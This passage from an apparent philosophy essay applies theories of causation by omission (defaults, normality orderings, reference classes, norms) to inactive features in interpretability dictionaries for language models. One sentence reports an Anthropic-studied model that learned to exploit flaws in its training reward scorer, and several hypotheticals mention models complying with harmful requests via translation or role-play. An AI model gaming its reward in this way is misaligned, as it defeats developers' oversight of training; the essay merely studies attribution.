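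$$\text{default}_K(i)=\sigma\Big(b_i+\sum_{s\in K}z_s\,w_{s\to i}\Big)$$

Someone who wants to keep zero as the default could reply that H has departed from its default, and that B is active on the second input because H is. This agrees with Hitchcock's principle, since B stays at zero if H and A do. But it also makes B's inactivity on the third input a return to default, so the rule would again prevent us from citing it.

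The default depends on what we put into $K$. If $K$ is empty, the default comes from the constant $b_i$ alone and is zero for any ReLU feature whose constant is not positive. If $K$ contains every feature that feeds into $i$, the default always equals the actual activation, so the feature can never depart from its default. A useful $K$ must lie between these extremes. It should contain what we take for granted when we ask our question and leave out what we are asking about. When we ask why the model named Jordan's sport instead of declining, we take for granted that a user has asked the assistant something, and we want to know what difference the name made. $K$ should therefore include the format of the prompt and the position at the start of the reply, but not the features for Jordan and for known answers.

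Once we have chosen $K$, the network's weights determine the default. Researchers can test it by inhibiting features outside $K$, as they did on the Karpathy prompt. The format makes a difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". They attribute the difference to later training, which teaches models not to guess when they respond as the assistant.

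Other features may have positive defaults in the same context. The Anthropic researchers also studied a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used to train it, for example by recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Features related to these flaws were active in every conversation with the assistant, including conversations unrelated to the flaws. If one of these features were inactive in some conversation, it would be departing from its default, even though its normal value in the text of a novel would be zero.

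Defaults of this kind would considerably shorten the list of absent causes. If an ordinary prompt activates about 300 features at each position, a context by itself probably activates no more than a few hundred. Only those features could count as departures when inactive, instead of nearly all of the 30 million. Nobody appears to have counted them, so this is a rough guess.

The method can also leave out an inactive feature that matters. Suppose a user mentions a holiday in Italy and then asks for the capital of France. The word "Italy" may excite a feature that promotes "Rome", while the question about France suppresses that feature. Its default is zero in the context of questions to the assistant, so under the rule we could not cite its inactivity as a cause, even though the model might have answered "Rome" without the suppression. We could add the mention of Italy to the context, but if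 we did this for every detail that excites a feature, each prompt would have its own context, and the defaults would no longer reflect what is usual for prompts of that kind.

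## Normality orderings over patterns of activation

The rule about defaults didn't help with the prompt that mentions a holiday in Italy and then asks for the capital of France. In that case, an inactive feature was at its default but still seemed worth citing. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank whole situations by how normal they are and use the ranking to grade causes. An inactive feature can then be more or less of a cause, and its grade can depend on what else is happening in the network.

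### How a ranking of situations grades causes

The account starts from a causal model. Factors outside the model supply the starting values for its structural equations, and Halpern and Hitchcock call a setting of these factors the *context*. For a language model, the prompt is the context. A *world* is any assignment of values to the variables inside the causal model, including assignments that violate the equations.

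A normality ordering ranks worlds, and $s \succeq s'$ means that world $s$ is at least as normal as world $s'$. As a rough guide, $s$ is more normal than $s'$ if some variables have more typical values in $s$ and none have less typical ones. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are usually incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

The ranking then constrains a test for causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. On this test, a fact is a cause of an outcome if changing the fact changes the outcome, possibly after we also set some other variables to chosen values. Those other settings must not alter the outcome by themselves. The world in which the outcome changes is the *witness*, and Halpern and Hitchcock require that

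$$\text{witness}\succeq\text{actual world}$$

The requirement follows the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who found that when people imagine that an event hadn't happened, they change what was exceptional about it rather than what was routine. If a fact has several witnesses, the most normal one determines its grade.

Suppose an assassin withholds poison from the victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. This case shows why it is useful to let some worlds be incomparable. The witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. Both substances are atypical in coffee, so this world is more typical than the actual one because it lacks the antidote, but less typical because it contains the poison. The two worlds are therefore incomparable. The witness fails the requirement that it be at least as typical as the actual world, so the antidote is not a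 cause of the victim's survival.

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the grading with an Irish court case from 1877. A lit match ignited rum aboard a ship, the ship burned, its insurer lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The insurer's loss led to the suicide only because the executive was unstable. The match led to it only because there were also rum, other flammable material and an insurance policy. The best witness for the match has to keep all these unusual facts in place, so it is less normal than the best witness for the loss, and the match is a lesser cause of the suicide. An inactive feature in an early layer would get a low grade for the same reason if it could affect the output only through several later features that are rarely active.

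The ordering has no effect on which counterfactuals are true, unlike in Menzies's account. This suits a neural network, because researchers can activate an inactive feature and measure the effect without deciding what is normal. They need the ordering only to decide which of the measured effects to cite.

### Four views of the dead flowers

A homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Let $H$ be 1 if the weather is hot, $W$ be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and $D$ be 1 if they die:

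$$D=H(1-W)$$

Writing worlds as $(H,W,D)$, the actual world is $(1,0,1)$. The witness for the hot weather is $(0,0,0)$, where the weather is cool and the flowers live without water. The witness for the neighbour's omission is $(1,1,0)$, where the neighbour waters them. Halpern and Hitchcock show that four views of omission in the literature correspond to different rankings of these three worlds:

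| View of omissions | Ranking | The neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | $(0,0,0)\succ(1,0,1)\succ(1,1,0)$ | Not a cause |
| Causes of a secondary kind (Dowe, Hall) | $(0,0,0)\succ(1,1,0)\succeq(1,0,1)$ | A lesser cause than the weather |
| Always causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ close or equal, both at least as normal as $(1,0,1)$ | About as good a cause as the weather |
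| Causes when they breach a norm (McGrath) | $(1,1,0)\succeq(1,0,1)$ only if the neighbour was supposed to water | Depends on the norm |

The symbol $\succ$ means "more normal than". All four views accept the same equation, so what seemed to be a disagreement about the nature of causation becomes a disagreement about a ranking, which the framework does not settle. On the ranking for Lewis and Schaffer, every other neighbour's omission is also a cause, so the profligacy problem returns. A useful ranking needs a reason to treat one person's watering as more normal than another's, and ranking features usefully also requires some reason.

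### A model with two inactive features

Consider an invented network with three features, each either on (1) or off (0). $K$ is a known-entity feature (not the set $K$ used earlier to define defaults), $C$ is a "can't answer" feature, and $Z$ is an unrelated feature that makes the model reply in French. The output $A$ is 1 if the model answers in English:

$$C=1-K,\qquad A=(1-C)(1-Z)$$

A user asks in English about a famous athlete, so $K=1$, $C=0$, $Z=0$ and $A=1$. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit, the known-answer features only partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the invented circuit has the same basic structure. Philosophers call this structure double prevention, because $K$ prevents $C$ from preventing the answer. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives an everyday example, in which Peter stops Jack from catching a bottle that Mike has knocked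 over.

The obvious witnesses come from switching on one inactive feature at a time. Worlds are written $(K,C,Z,A)$:

| World | How to reach it | Equation broken |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0,1)$ | The actual run | None |
| $(1,1,0,0)$ | Switch $C$ on | $C=1-K$ |
| $(1,0,1,0)$ | Switch $Z$ on | None |

By the simple counterfactual test, the inactivity of $C$ and the inactivity of $Z$ are equally good causes. The *degree of responsibility*, another graded notion, does not separate them either. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five other votes would have to change before the result depended on any one voter, so each voter's degree of responsibility is $1/(5+1)$, or one sixth. If the result were 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters would have a degree of 1. In the network, the output already depends on each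 of $C$ and $Z$ without any other change, so both have a degree of 1.

We would like the ordering to favour $C$, whose inactivity on this prompt is due to the athlete's fame, but at first it favours $Z$. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically obey their equations unless there is reason to think otherwise. Their companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), uses the equations to generate most of the ordering and lists the exceptions separately. The witness for $C$ breaks an equation, so it is less normal than the actual world, and $C$'s inactivity is not a cause. The witness for $Z$ breaks no equation, so if we knew nothing about $Z$ and treated both its values as equally typical, its inactivity would be a cause.

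### Why every witness looks abnormal

$Z$ has this advantage only because the model leaves out whatever determines $Z$. In a real network, the prompt determines whether the French feature is active as strictly as it determines everything else. If we add an equation for $Z$, the witness for $Z$ will violate that equation.

The difficulty arises for any ordering that respects the equations for every feature. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) defines an ordering as *respecting the equations* for a variable in a given context if no world where the variable breaks its equation is at least as normal as the actual world. Given the prompt, only the actual world obeys all the equations. A witness has to differ from the actual world, so at least one feature breaks its equation there. The witness therefore fails the requirement that it be at least as normal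 as the actual world, and no feature, active or inactive, is a cause of anything.

Halpern imposes this condition only on variables added to an existing model. Without it, we can keep adding variables so that a fact alternates between being a cause and not being one, even though every relation between the old variables stays the same. The condition prevents an added variable from turning a single fact that was not a cause into one. This would reassure anyone who enlarges a dictionary, but it applies only if the larger dictionary keeps the old features and the relations between them, and a separately trained dictionary generally does not.

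For the other variables, Halpern points out that witnesses in nearly all the standard examples break the equations of the context. For example, when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and it shatters, the witness for Suzy's throw is a world where neither of them throws. That world conflicts with the context, but we judge it normal because we ignore the context and see nothing strange about two children not throwing rocks.

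One way to do the same for $C$ is to rank the ways in which a variable might depend on what is upstream of it, as Halpern and Hitchcock do for a pair of bodyguards who stage a rescue. One adds an antidote to a drink, and the other adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. Halpern and Hitchcock think it most typical for the second bodyguard to add no poison whatever happens, less typical for him to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for him to add it regardless. In the witness $(1,1,0,0)$, $C$ is active despite $K$. To call that typical, we would need a range of cases in which $C$ sometimes ignores $K$. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so in this model $C$ depends on $K$ in the same way on every prompt. Networks from other training runs might differ, but we would learn more about training than about this answer by comparing this network with them.

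It is better to change $K$ as well. The Halpern–Pearl test allows this, because with $C$ held at 0, switching $K$ off leaves the output in English. Switching $K$ off and $C$ on gives the world $(0,1,0,0)$, which obeys both equations. An ordinary prompt about someone unknown would lead to this world, so the witness avoids the unnatural internal states that researchers can produce by switching on one feature alone.

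In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) offer some evidence that keeping such dependencies matters. They computed Halpern–Pearl causes for a neural network's predictions without a normality ordering. In a case study of food assistance in the United States, ignoring the dependencies between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to their causal model. The variables were inputs to the network, not features inside it, and their method handled causal models of up to 28 variables, far fewer than a dictionary contains.

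The world $(0,1,0,0)$ is also the witness for $K$ being active, so the activity of $K$ and the inactivity of $C$ receive the same grade. This seems right, since they are two stages of one mechanism. But $K$ is active because the prompt names a famous athlete, so this world, where $K$ is off, is impossible given the prompt. Among questions about people in general, it may be more common than the actual world. We therefore have to say which inputs we are comparing a witness with before we can call it normal or abnormal.

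### The ranking depends on the reference class

The *reference class* is the set of inputs against which we judge whether a feature's inactivity is usual. The distinction between causes and background conditions depends on a similar choice. When a match starts a fire, we treat the oxygen in the air as background because a world without it would be very abnormal. Halpern and Hitchcock note that the ranking changes if the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. The oxygen can then be as good a cause as the match.

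Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss a dam that holds during exceptionally heavy rain and so saves a town. If dams typically hold, the dam's holding is not a cause of the town's survival. They suggest letting the typical behaviour depend on the rain, since it would not be strange for a dam to break in such rain. This amounts to comparing the dam with other dams in heavy rain instead of with all dams.

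For the two inactive features, a simple rule is to rank each witness by how often the feature it switches on is active in the reference class. If the feature is active on more than half of the inputs, its inactivity is atypical, and the witness meets the requirement. Suppose that the French feature is active not only before replies in French but throughout any French text, and that the user in our example is in France but writes in English. The prompt then belongs to all three of the classes below, whose percentages are invented:

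| Reference class | $C$ active | $Z$ active | More normal witness | Inactivity that counts as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about people | 70% | 1% | $C$ | $C$ |
| All text | 0.01% | 2% | $Z$ | Neither |
| Conversations with users in France | 5% | 90% | $Z$ | $Z$ |

The order of $C$ and $Z$ reverses when we move from questions about people to all text, although the network, the prompt and the effects of both features stay the same. In all text, neither feature is active often enough to meet the requirement, so only their relative grades change. Among conversations with users in France, the verdicts also reverse, and the inactivity of the French feature is the cause of the English answer.

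Can we avoid the choice by putting more into the model? The equation $C=1-K$ takes for granted that a user has asked about a person, which is false of most text. Let $H$ be 1 when a user has asked such a question, so that the fuller equation is

$$C=H(1-K)$$

We can compare complete patterns of activation by how often they occur in all text. The actual pattern and the pattern for an unknown person are both rare because they have $H=1$. But the unknown person's pattern is more common, by 70 to 30, so $C$'s inactivity counts as a cause even when the reference class is all text. The pattern that differs from the actual one only in having $Z$ on is 99 times rarer, so $Z$'s inactivity does not count as a cause.

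This ranking still depends on a choice of reference class, which we now make by choosing which variables to include and hold fixed. Keeping $H$ at 1 in every world we compare has the same effect as limiting the class to questions about people. If the model instead had a variable for whether the user is in France, keeping that variable fixed would favour $Z$.

### A numerical measure of causal strength

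The Halpern and Hitchcock ordering gives ranks but no quantities. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a number between 0 and 1. Their idea is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and imagine normal ones more often. For a factor that is present with probability $q$, the strength is

$$(1-q)\times\text{necessity}+q\times\text{sufficiency}$$

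Necessity is the probability that the outcome would disappear if we removed the factor and changed nothing else. Sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would occur if the factor were present and everything else could vary. Icard and colleagues intend $q$ to reflect both how common the factor is and whether it conforms to rules about what should happen, but for features we can use frequency alone.

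Here the factors are the inactivity of $C$ and the inactivity of $Z$, with probabilities $q_C$ and $q_Z$. An English answer requires both, so each has a necessity of 1. If the two features vary independently, the sufficiency of $C$'s inactivity is $q_Z$, because the answer will be in English only if $Z$ is also inactive. Its strength is therefore

$$(1-q_C)+q_C\,q_Z$$

Among questions about people, $q_C=0.3$ and $q_Z=0.99$. The inactivity of $C$ has a strength of $0.7+0.3\times0.99=0.997$, and the inactivity of $Z$ has a strength of $0.01+0.99\times0.3=0.307$. With the frequencies for all text, the same calculation gives 0.980 for $C$ and 0.9999 for $Z$. The order reverses again, but this time both strengths are close to the maximum.

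The high values are a serious problem for sparse dictionaries. If nearly every feature is inactive on nearly every input, then when we fix one feature at zero, the others will almost certainly be zero too, so the inactivity of that one feature looks almost sufficient for the output. In the earlier example, any of 13 inactive features could have flipped the token. If each is active on one input in 100,000, each of the 13 absences has a strength of about 0.9999. When two features could flip the token only together, the inactivity of either one is enough to keep the token unchanged, so its necessity is 0, its sufficiency is 1, and its strength is 0.99999. The simple model had about 750,000 such pairs.

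A low score is also hard to interpret. *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe 2016), an earlier version of the work, shows that the strength of a factor present along with the outcome is never exactly zero. Among questions about people, a feature that is almost always inactive and has no effect on the output would score about 0.297, only slightly less than $Z$. The measure therefore makes sense only for features that have already passed the counterfactual test. Even then, it is better for comparing two absences in a narrow reference class than for shortening a long list.

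Icard and colleagues designed the measure to match people's judgements about cases with two factors, not to search a dictionary. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that a similar account, by Halpern and Hitchcock, fails to match people's judgements in variations on a simple case.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that makes the dependence on the analyst explicit. It averages over many possible witnesses instead of looking for the best one. The analyst supplies a probability distribution over the alternative values of each candidate cause, and another over which variables to examine or hold fixed. In one example, a match dropped two hundred feet from a petrol station singes a squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the station and sets it alight. Some witness makes dropping the match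 a cause of the fire, just as if it had fallen beside the pump, but a distribution that gives little weight to such flukes lowers the score. For an inactive feature, the distribution over alternative values would specify how often we should imagine it active and how strongly. A reference class could supply both.

### Is any reference class privileged?

If the standard class is all text, ranking features by how often they are active would exclude almost every absence as a cause, including the absence of the "can't answer" feature. All text otherwise has a good claim to be the standard class, because it is close to the data researchers usually train dictionaries on, and using it for every prompt would remove a choice that might otherwise be arbitrary.

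A useful class has to be narrower than all text and wider than the prompt, but the network's weights don't determine how narrow it should be. When estimating the chance of an event, statisticians often prefer the narrowest class for which they have enough data, but here narrowing the class can change whether an inactive feature counts as a cause. If we narrow the class from questions about people to questions about athletes, most of the names may be famous, and $C$ might be active on only 20% of the inputs. Its inactivity would then be typical and no longer count as a cause. On questions about this particular athlete, $C$ is never active. The narrowest possible class contains only the prompt itself, and there every witness is abnormal.

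As with defaults, the question we are asking can guide the choice of class. Questions about people are the natural class if we ask why the model answered instead of declining, and conversations with users in France are a better one if we ask why a user in France got an answer in English. The two explanations cite different absences but don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Similarly, for the prompt about a holiday in Italy, a feature that promotes "Rome" may usually be active among prompts that mention Italy and then ask for a capital. If so, we can cite its inactivity when someone asks why the mention of Italy made no difference.

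Halpern and Hitchcock accept that normality is partly subjective and depends on context. They reply that we should look for objectivity in the equations, and that people can defend or criticise an ordering on rational grounds, as lawyers do when they argue about what a defendant should have done. Halpern similarly counts it as an advantage that his definition identifies causes only relative to a model, because people can then argue about which model represents the world better.

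This suggests that anyone who cites an inactive feature as a cause should name the reference class. "The inactivity of $C$ caused the English answer" is incomplete, but adding "relative to questions about people" makes it a definite claim that others can check. Naming the class also prevents apparent disagreements between researchers who have different classes in mind.

I don't think naming the class is enough, though. For almost any inactive feature that could have changed the output, we can build a reference class from all the prompts that activate it plus the prompt we are explaining. The feature is active on nearly every input in that class, so its inactivity on our prompt is atypical and counts as a cause. A researcher free to choose a class after examining the features could defend any absence on the list this way, while naming the class honestly each time.

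To prevent this, researchers should describe the class in terms of the inputs, without mentioning the features they want to cite, and should choose it before looking at which features are inactive. They should also check whether the verdict holds in neighbouring classes. In the invented network, the inactivity of $C$ counts as a cause among questions about people but not among questions about athletes, so a reader who learned only the first result would overestimate how secure the explanation is.

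## Statistical, functional and prescriptive norms for features

Frequency is only one standard for judging an absence. Suppose the gardener has never kept a promise. His failure to water the plant is then expected, yet it still seems to be a cause of the plant's death, because he had promised to water it. Philosophers who appeal to norms want a condition that covers promises and duties as well as habits.

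### The norm condition and McGrath's version of it

Beebee states such a condition before rejecting it. The absence of an event of type A caused an event b if and only if

1. b would not have occurred if an A-type event had occurred, and
2. the absence is abnormal or violates a moral, legal, epistemic or other norm.

The first clause is the counterfactual test, and the second selects among the omissions that pass it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in a classic book on causation in the law, relied on abnormality alone. That works for Flora, whose failure to water the orchids was abnormal because she usually watered them. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton replied with cases where nothing unusual happens. If a man ignores his dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind, his neglect is a cause even if he always neglects the dog. In Beebee's football example, England lose, and the attacker's failure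 to reach a cross counts as a cause of the defeat. The goalkeeper's failure to reach it does not, although he would have scored if he had reached it.

Sarah McGrath defends a related view in *Causation by Omission: A Dilemma* (2005), that an omission causes an event if the omitted act is a *normal would-be preventer* of that event. This means that if something had prevented the event, it would have been normal, by some standard actually in force, for an act of that type to do so. It would be normal for the gardener, but not the Queen, to keep the plant alive by watering it. The standard can come from a promise, a habit, a biological function or the design of an artefact, so an alarm clock's failure to ring can cause someone to be late.

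Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, shows that McGrath's proposal differs from the claim that only abnormal absences are causes, although it is often read that way. When someone cocks a single-action revolver, a part called the sear holds the hammer back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, the hammer falls and the gun fires. The sear's not blocking the hammer seems to be a cause of the shot, but it is not abnormal, since this happens whenever someone pulls a working revolver's trigger. McGrath can still count it as a cause, because the sear's blocking the hammer is the normal way for a cocked gun not to fire.

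The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble the sear. The format of a question excites these features, which is like cocking the hammer, and a famous name suppresses them, which is like pulling the trigger. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, the inactivity of a "can't answer" feature is a sign that the network is working properly. A rule that counts an omission as a cause only when it breaches proper functioning would leave this inactivity out of the explanation. McGrath's proposal would include it, because if the model had not answered, it would have been normal for those features to have prevented the answer.

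Vaassen also offers a case against McGrath's proposal. In a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, so the sear can stop the shot only by malfunctioning. Blocking by the sear is therefore not a normal preventer of the shot, yet the sear's not blocking still seems to be a cause of it. Similarly, if a famous name in a network both excited a "can't answer" feature and always suppressed it more strongly, the feature could stop the answer only through a fault. McGrath's proposal would then wrongly exclude the feature's inactivity from the causes of the answer.

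### How norms shape people's judgements

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask why people need the concept of an actual cause when a causal model already predicts what would happen under any intervention. They answer that the concept picks out suitable targets for correction. A student who fails a test would have passed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility is useful for her to consider.

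Their main illustration is an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A philosophy department's receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both groups do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. According to *Cause and Norm*, participants who rated the statement that the professor caused the problem gave it an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), while those who rated the same statement about the assistant tended to disagree. Frequency can't easily explain the difference, because professors typically take pens too.

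Taking a pen is an action, so the study does not show whether norms affect judgements about omissions. Randolph Clarke and colleagues (2015) tested this with a story about two drivers approaching a junction. Greta has a green light, Rachel has a red light, neither brakes, and they collide. Participants were more willing to call Rachel's not braking a cause than Greta's. Henne and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether people deny that a normal omission is a cause or only agree less strongly, so they asked yes-or-no questions.

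In one story, a player in an invented ball game does not warn his teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out of the game. The rules either allow such warnings or forbid them. In another, Kate does not oil a machine and it breaks down. Oiling it is Janet's job, and Kate either is or is not her backup. A memory test used a longer version of this story, which said that Kate's omission "allowed" the breakdown. The researchers recorded how many people later remembered the word as "caused":

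| Measure | Omission breaches a norm | Omission breaches no norm |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that not warning the teammate was a cause | 21 of 29 (72%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Agree that Kate's not oiling the machine was a cause | 34 of 37 (92%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Misremember "allowed" as "caused" | 51 of 72 (71%) | 31 of 64 (48%) |

Most people deny that a normal omission is a cause, though more than a fifth disagree. Around 95% of participants named Janet's omission as a cause in both versions of the machine story, so a second breach did not stop them from citing the first. The effect was smaller in the memory test, which guards against participants giving the answer they think the researchers want.

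Henne and colleagues also tested Beebee's suggestion that people call omissions causes because they confuse causation with explanation. They asked some students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown and others whether the machine broke down because of it. Average ratings on a 14-point scale were almost identical, at 10.73 and 10.63, and students who did better on a test of reflective thinking answered no differently. The researchers take the absence of a reflection effect as evidence against Beebee, but admit that a negative result is weak support. The similar averages also fit her suggestion, since people who do not distinguish the two ideas would answer both questions alike.

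Another worry is that people say Professor Smith caused the problem because they want to blame him. If blame explained all the results, we could learn little from them about features, which nobody blames. However, *Graded Causation and Defaults* reports that Hitchcock and Knobe found the same effect with norms of proper functioning, which apply to machines.

Hitchcock and Knobe think that norms affect causal judgments indirectly, by changing which counterfactuals seem relevant. In *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, Henne (2019) came to a similar view and qualified his earlier conclusions. He reports evidence that norms have less influence once people consider the relevant alternatives. If so, a norm is one way to make an alternative relevant, and something else might do the same for a feature.

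### Statistical norms

A statistical norm for a feature is its firing rate in some reference class, so what counts as normal depends on the class. Beebee gives an everyday example. Suppose Flora often starts doing favours for her neighbours and always stops after about a month. If she stops watering a neighbour's orchids after thirty days, that is abnormal compared with the past month but normal compared with her other favours, and Beebee sees no principled way to choose between the two comparisons.

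Rarity also cannot make something a cause. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* quotes the philosopher Stephen Mumford, who points out that every lottery draw produces an extremely improbable set of numbers. Likewise, if 300 features out of 30 million are active at a token position, that exact set may never have occurred before. Its improbability does not show whether anything went wrong or which absences matter.

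The more practical difficulty is that regular failures count as normal under a statistical norm. Suppose a feature for harmful requests is active on 95% of such requests in English but only 2% of those in Welsh, and the model complies with a harmful request in Welsh. The feature's inactivity is normal for harmful requests in Welsh, but a developer investigating the failure would still want to know about it, just as the dog owner's neglect matters even if it is consistent.

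### Functional norms

A functional norm requires a part of a system to do what it is for. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive, and an alarm clock is for ringing because someone designed it to ring. The comparable history for a dictionary feature is its training, which kept the feature because it helped to rebuild the network's internal states with few active features. If that is its function, the feature can be inactive on a harmful request and still do what it is for, provided that other features rebuild the state well enough.

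It is more plausible that the network's own mechanisms have functions. Training adjusted the network's weights because the changes improved its predictions or, later, its behaviour as an assistant. The later training apparently taught Claude 3.5 Haiku not to guess, so we can reasonably say that the function of the mechanism described by the "can't answer" features is to stop the model from guessing when it lacks information.

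This gives different results for the prompts about Andrej Karpathy and Michael Jordan. Known-answer features suppressed the "can't answer" features on both prompts. The suppression was correct on the Jordan prompt, but it looks like a malfunction on the Karpathy prompt, where the model did not have the answer.

The function belongs to the network's mechanism, and a dictionary feature has that function only if it describes the mechanism accurately. A second dictionary might divide the mechanism differently, and some of its features might have no counterpart in the network. Training also changes millions of weights together, so a direction can persist as a by-product of something useful without having a function itself.

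Researchers usually infer a feature's purpose from the texts that activate it. If its purpose is to respond to whatever it does respond to, it can never malfunction. If we give it a broader label, such as "harmful requests", an apparent failure may be a fault in the label. For example, the feature might really respond to violent vocabulary, so it would be working correctly when it is inactive on a politely worded request for help with poisoning someone.

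### A false alarm from feature absorption

Functional norms also give false alarms when one feature takes over part of another's role, which researchers call *feature absorption*. For example, the feature for words that start with S is inactive on "short" because a more specific feature covers that word. The general feature seems to have failed, although the network may still represent the initial S well.

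A small example shows why training favours this. Let the first coordinate of the internal state be how strongly the network represents "starts with S", and the second how strongly it represents the particular word "short". The word "sun" gives the state $(1,0)$, and "short" gives $(1,1)$. The dictionary has a general S feature with the direction $(1,0)$. It could rebuild the state for "short" in two ways:

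$$1\cdot(1,0)+1\cdot(0,1)=(1,1),\qquad 1.41\cdot(0.71,\,0.71)\approx(1,1)$$

Separate features for the initial S and the particular word need a total activation of 2. A single feature that combines them needs 1.41, so it adds less to the sparsity penalty. In a TopK dictionary, it also takes one place instead of two. With the encoder vectors $(1,-1)$ for the general feature and $(0,\,1.41)$ for the combined feature, the general feature is active on "sun" and inactive on "short".

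Now suppose that a long and distracting prompt asks whether a word starts with S, and that in this context the model answers "yes" only if the first coordinate is above 1.5. It gets both words wrong:

| Word | State | General S feature | Feature for "short" | Answer | Answer after adding 1 unit of the general feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| short | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | No | Yes |

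The network represents the initial S as strongly for "short" as for "sun", where the general feature is active and the answer is still wrong. The error comes from what the later layers do with the information. The general feature's inactivity on "short" seems to meet both clauses of the norm condition, because adding the feature corrects the answer and a feature for words that start with S should be active on one. But adding it raises the first coordinate to 2, twice its ordinary value, rather than restoring a missing S.

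To detect this, researchers can look for the concept in the internal state without relying on the feature, for instance by training a simple classifier on the states. If the classifier finds the initial S in "short", the general feature's inactivity is probably an artefact of the dictionary. Researchers could also group the general feature with the specific ones and check whether the whole group is inactive, provided that they find all the specific features.

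The same check matters for safety. A feature for requests about chemical weapons could absorb part of a general feature for harmful requests. If the model then complied with such a request because the user framed it as role-play, the general feature's inactivity would look like the reason, even though the network had detected the harm.

### Prescriptive norms

A prescriptive norm for a network comes from what its developers or users require, such as declining harmful requests. This requirement applies to the output rather than to any feature. Suppose the model complies with a request for help with a poisoning while three features are inactive: one for harmful requests, one that makes the model end its reply immediately, and one that makes it write about gardening. Activating any of them would have kept the instructions out of the reply.

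McGrath's proposal helps here because it would have been normal for a response to the harm to prevent the harmful reply, but not for a change of subject to gardening to prevent it. Hitchcock and Knobe's idea about correction supports the same distinction. A developer could make the model more responsive to harmful requests without damaging its answers to other questions, whereas more activity in the gardening feature would be a nuisance almost everywhere. However, Hitchcock and Knobe offer suitability for correction as a reason to have a norm-sensitive concept of cause, not as a definition of cause, so researchers still have to say which norm applies.

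An explanation that singles out a particular feature has to combine the developer's requirement with a claim about function, much as Beebee's example combines the aim of winning with the attacker's job of scoring. The requirement makes the harmful reply an error, and the claim about function identifies the feature, or group of features, whose function is to prevent it. If absorption or a misleading label makes the claim about function false, the explanation will cite the wrong feature even when everyone agrees about the requirement.

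Prescriptive norms are also more useful for explaining errors than for explaining correct answers. When a model correctly completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", no inactive feature was obviously required to be active. If the second clause of Beebee's condition covered only prescriptive norms, it would count no absence as a cause in this case.

### Do norms make causation subjective?

Beebee thinks the norm condition describes ordinary usage well, but that causal facts cannot depend on human standards. In one of her examples, a drug has harmful side effects. If you think the manufacturer could have foreseen them and I do not, the norm condition makes its failure to warn patients a cause by your standards but not by mine.

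*Graded Causation and Defaults* expands this into several worries, including that norms would make causation socially constructed and value-laden. Halpern and Hitchcock again reply that the equations stay objective and only the selection of causes varies. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, goes further by keeping norms out of actual causation too. On McDonald's view, causation holds relative to a set of possibilities, and norms only influence which set people have in mind. For example, the assistant's taking a pen is a cause of the receptionist's problem relative to possibilities in which the professor still takes one. On this view, that relation is as real as the one involving the professor, but people pay less attention to it.

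Suppose a model refuses to write a villain's threats for a novelist, and activating a feature for fiction would have made it comply. The novelist thinks the model should recognise fiction and cites that feature's inactivity as a cause of the refusal. The developer wants the model to refuse such requests in any setting and sees nothing abnormal in the feature's inactivity. Both can run the same intervention and get the same result, so they disagree about what the model should do.

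The reply is limited when applied to dictionaries. Halpern and Hitchcock say that once someone has chosen suitable variables, one set of equations is objectively correct. But training chose a dictionary's variables, and the resulting equations only approximate the network. The effect of adding a given direction to the network's state on a given prompt does not depend on anyone's norms. Researchers can report this effect separately from their reason for citing it, so that a reader who rejects the norm can still use the measurement.

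Researchers who appeal to norms also need to specify which kind they mean, because people easily slide from what is usual to what is right. Halpern and Hitchcock mention schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if the majority's habit were a rule. If a feature is active on only 2% of prompts of some kind, its activity on one of them is unusual but not necessarily a mistake.

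### Norms that assume the answer

Some norms cannot select causes because applying them requires us to know the causes already. "Do not cause errors" is an obvious example. Suppose an error depends on feature $i$ being inactive, so that the first clause of the norm condition holds. Write $C_i$ for the claim that the feature's inactivity caused the error. The second clause holds if the inactivity breached the norm, which it did if and only if it caused the error. The condition then reduces to

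$$C_i\ \text{if and only if}\ C_i$$

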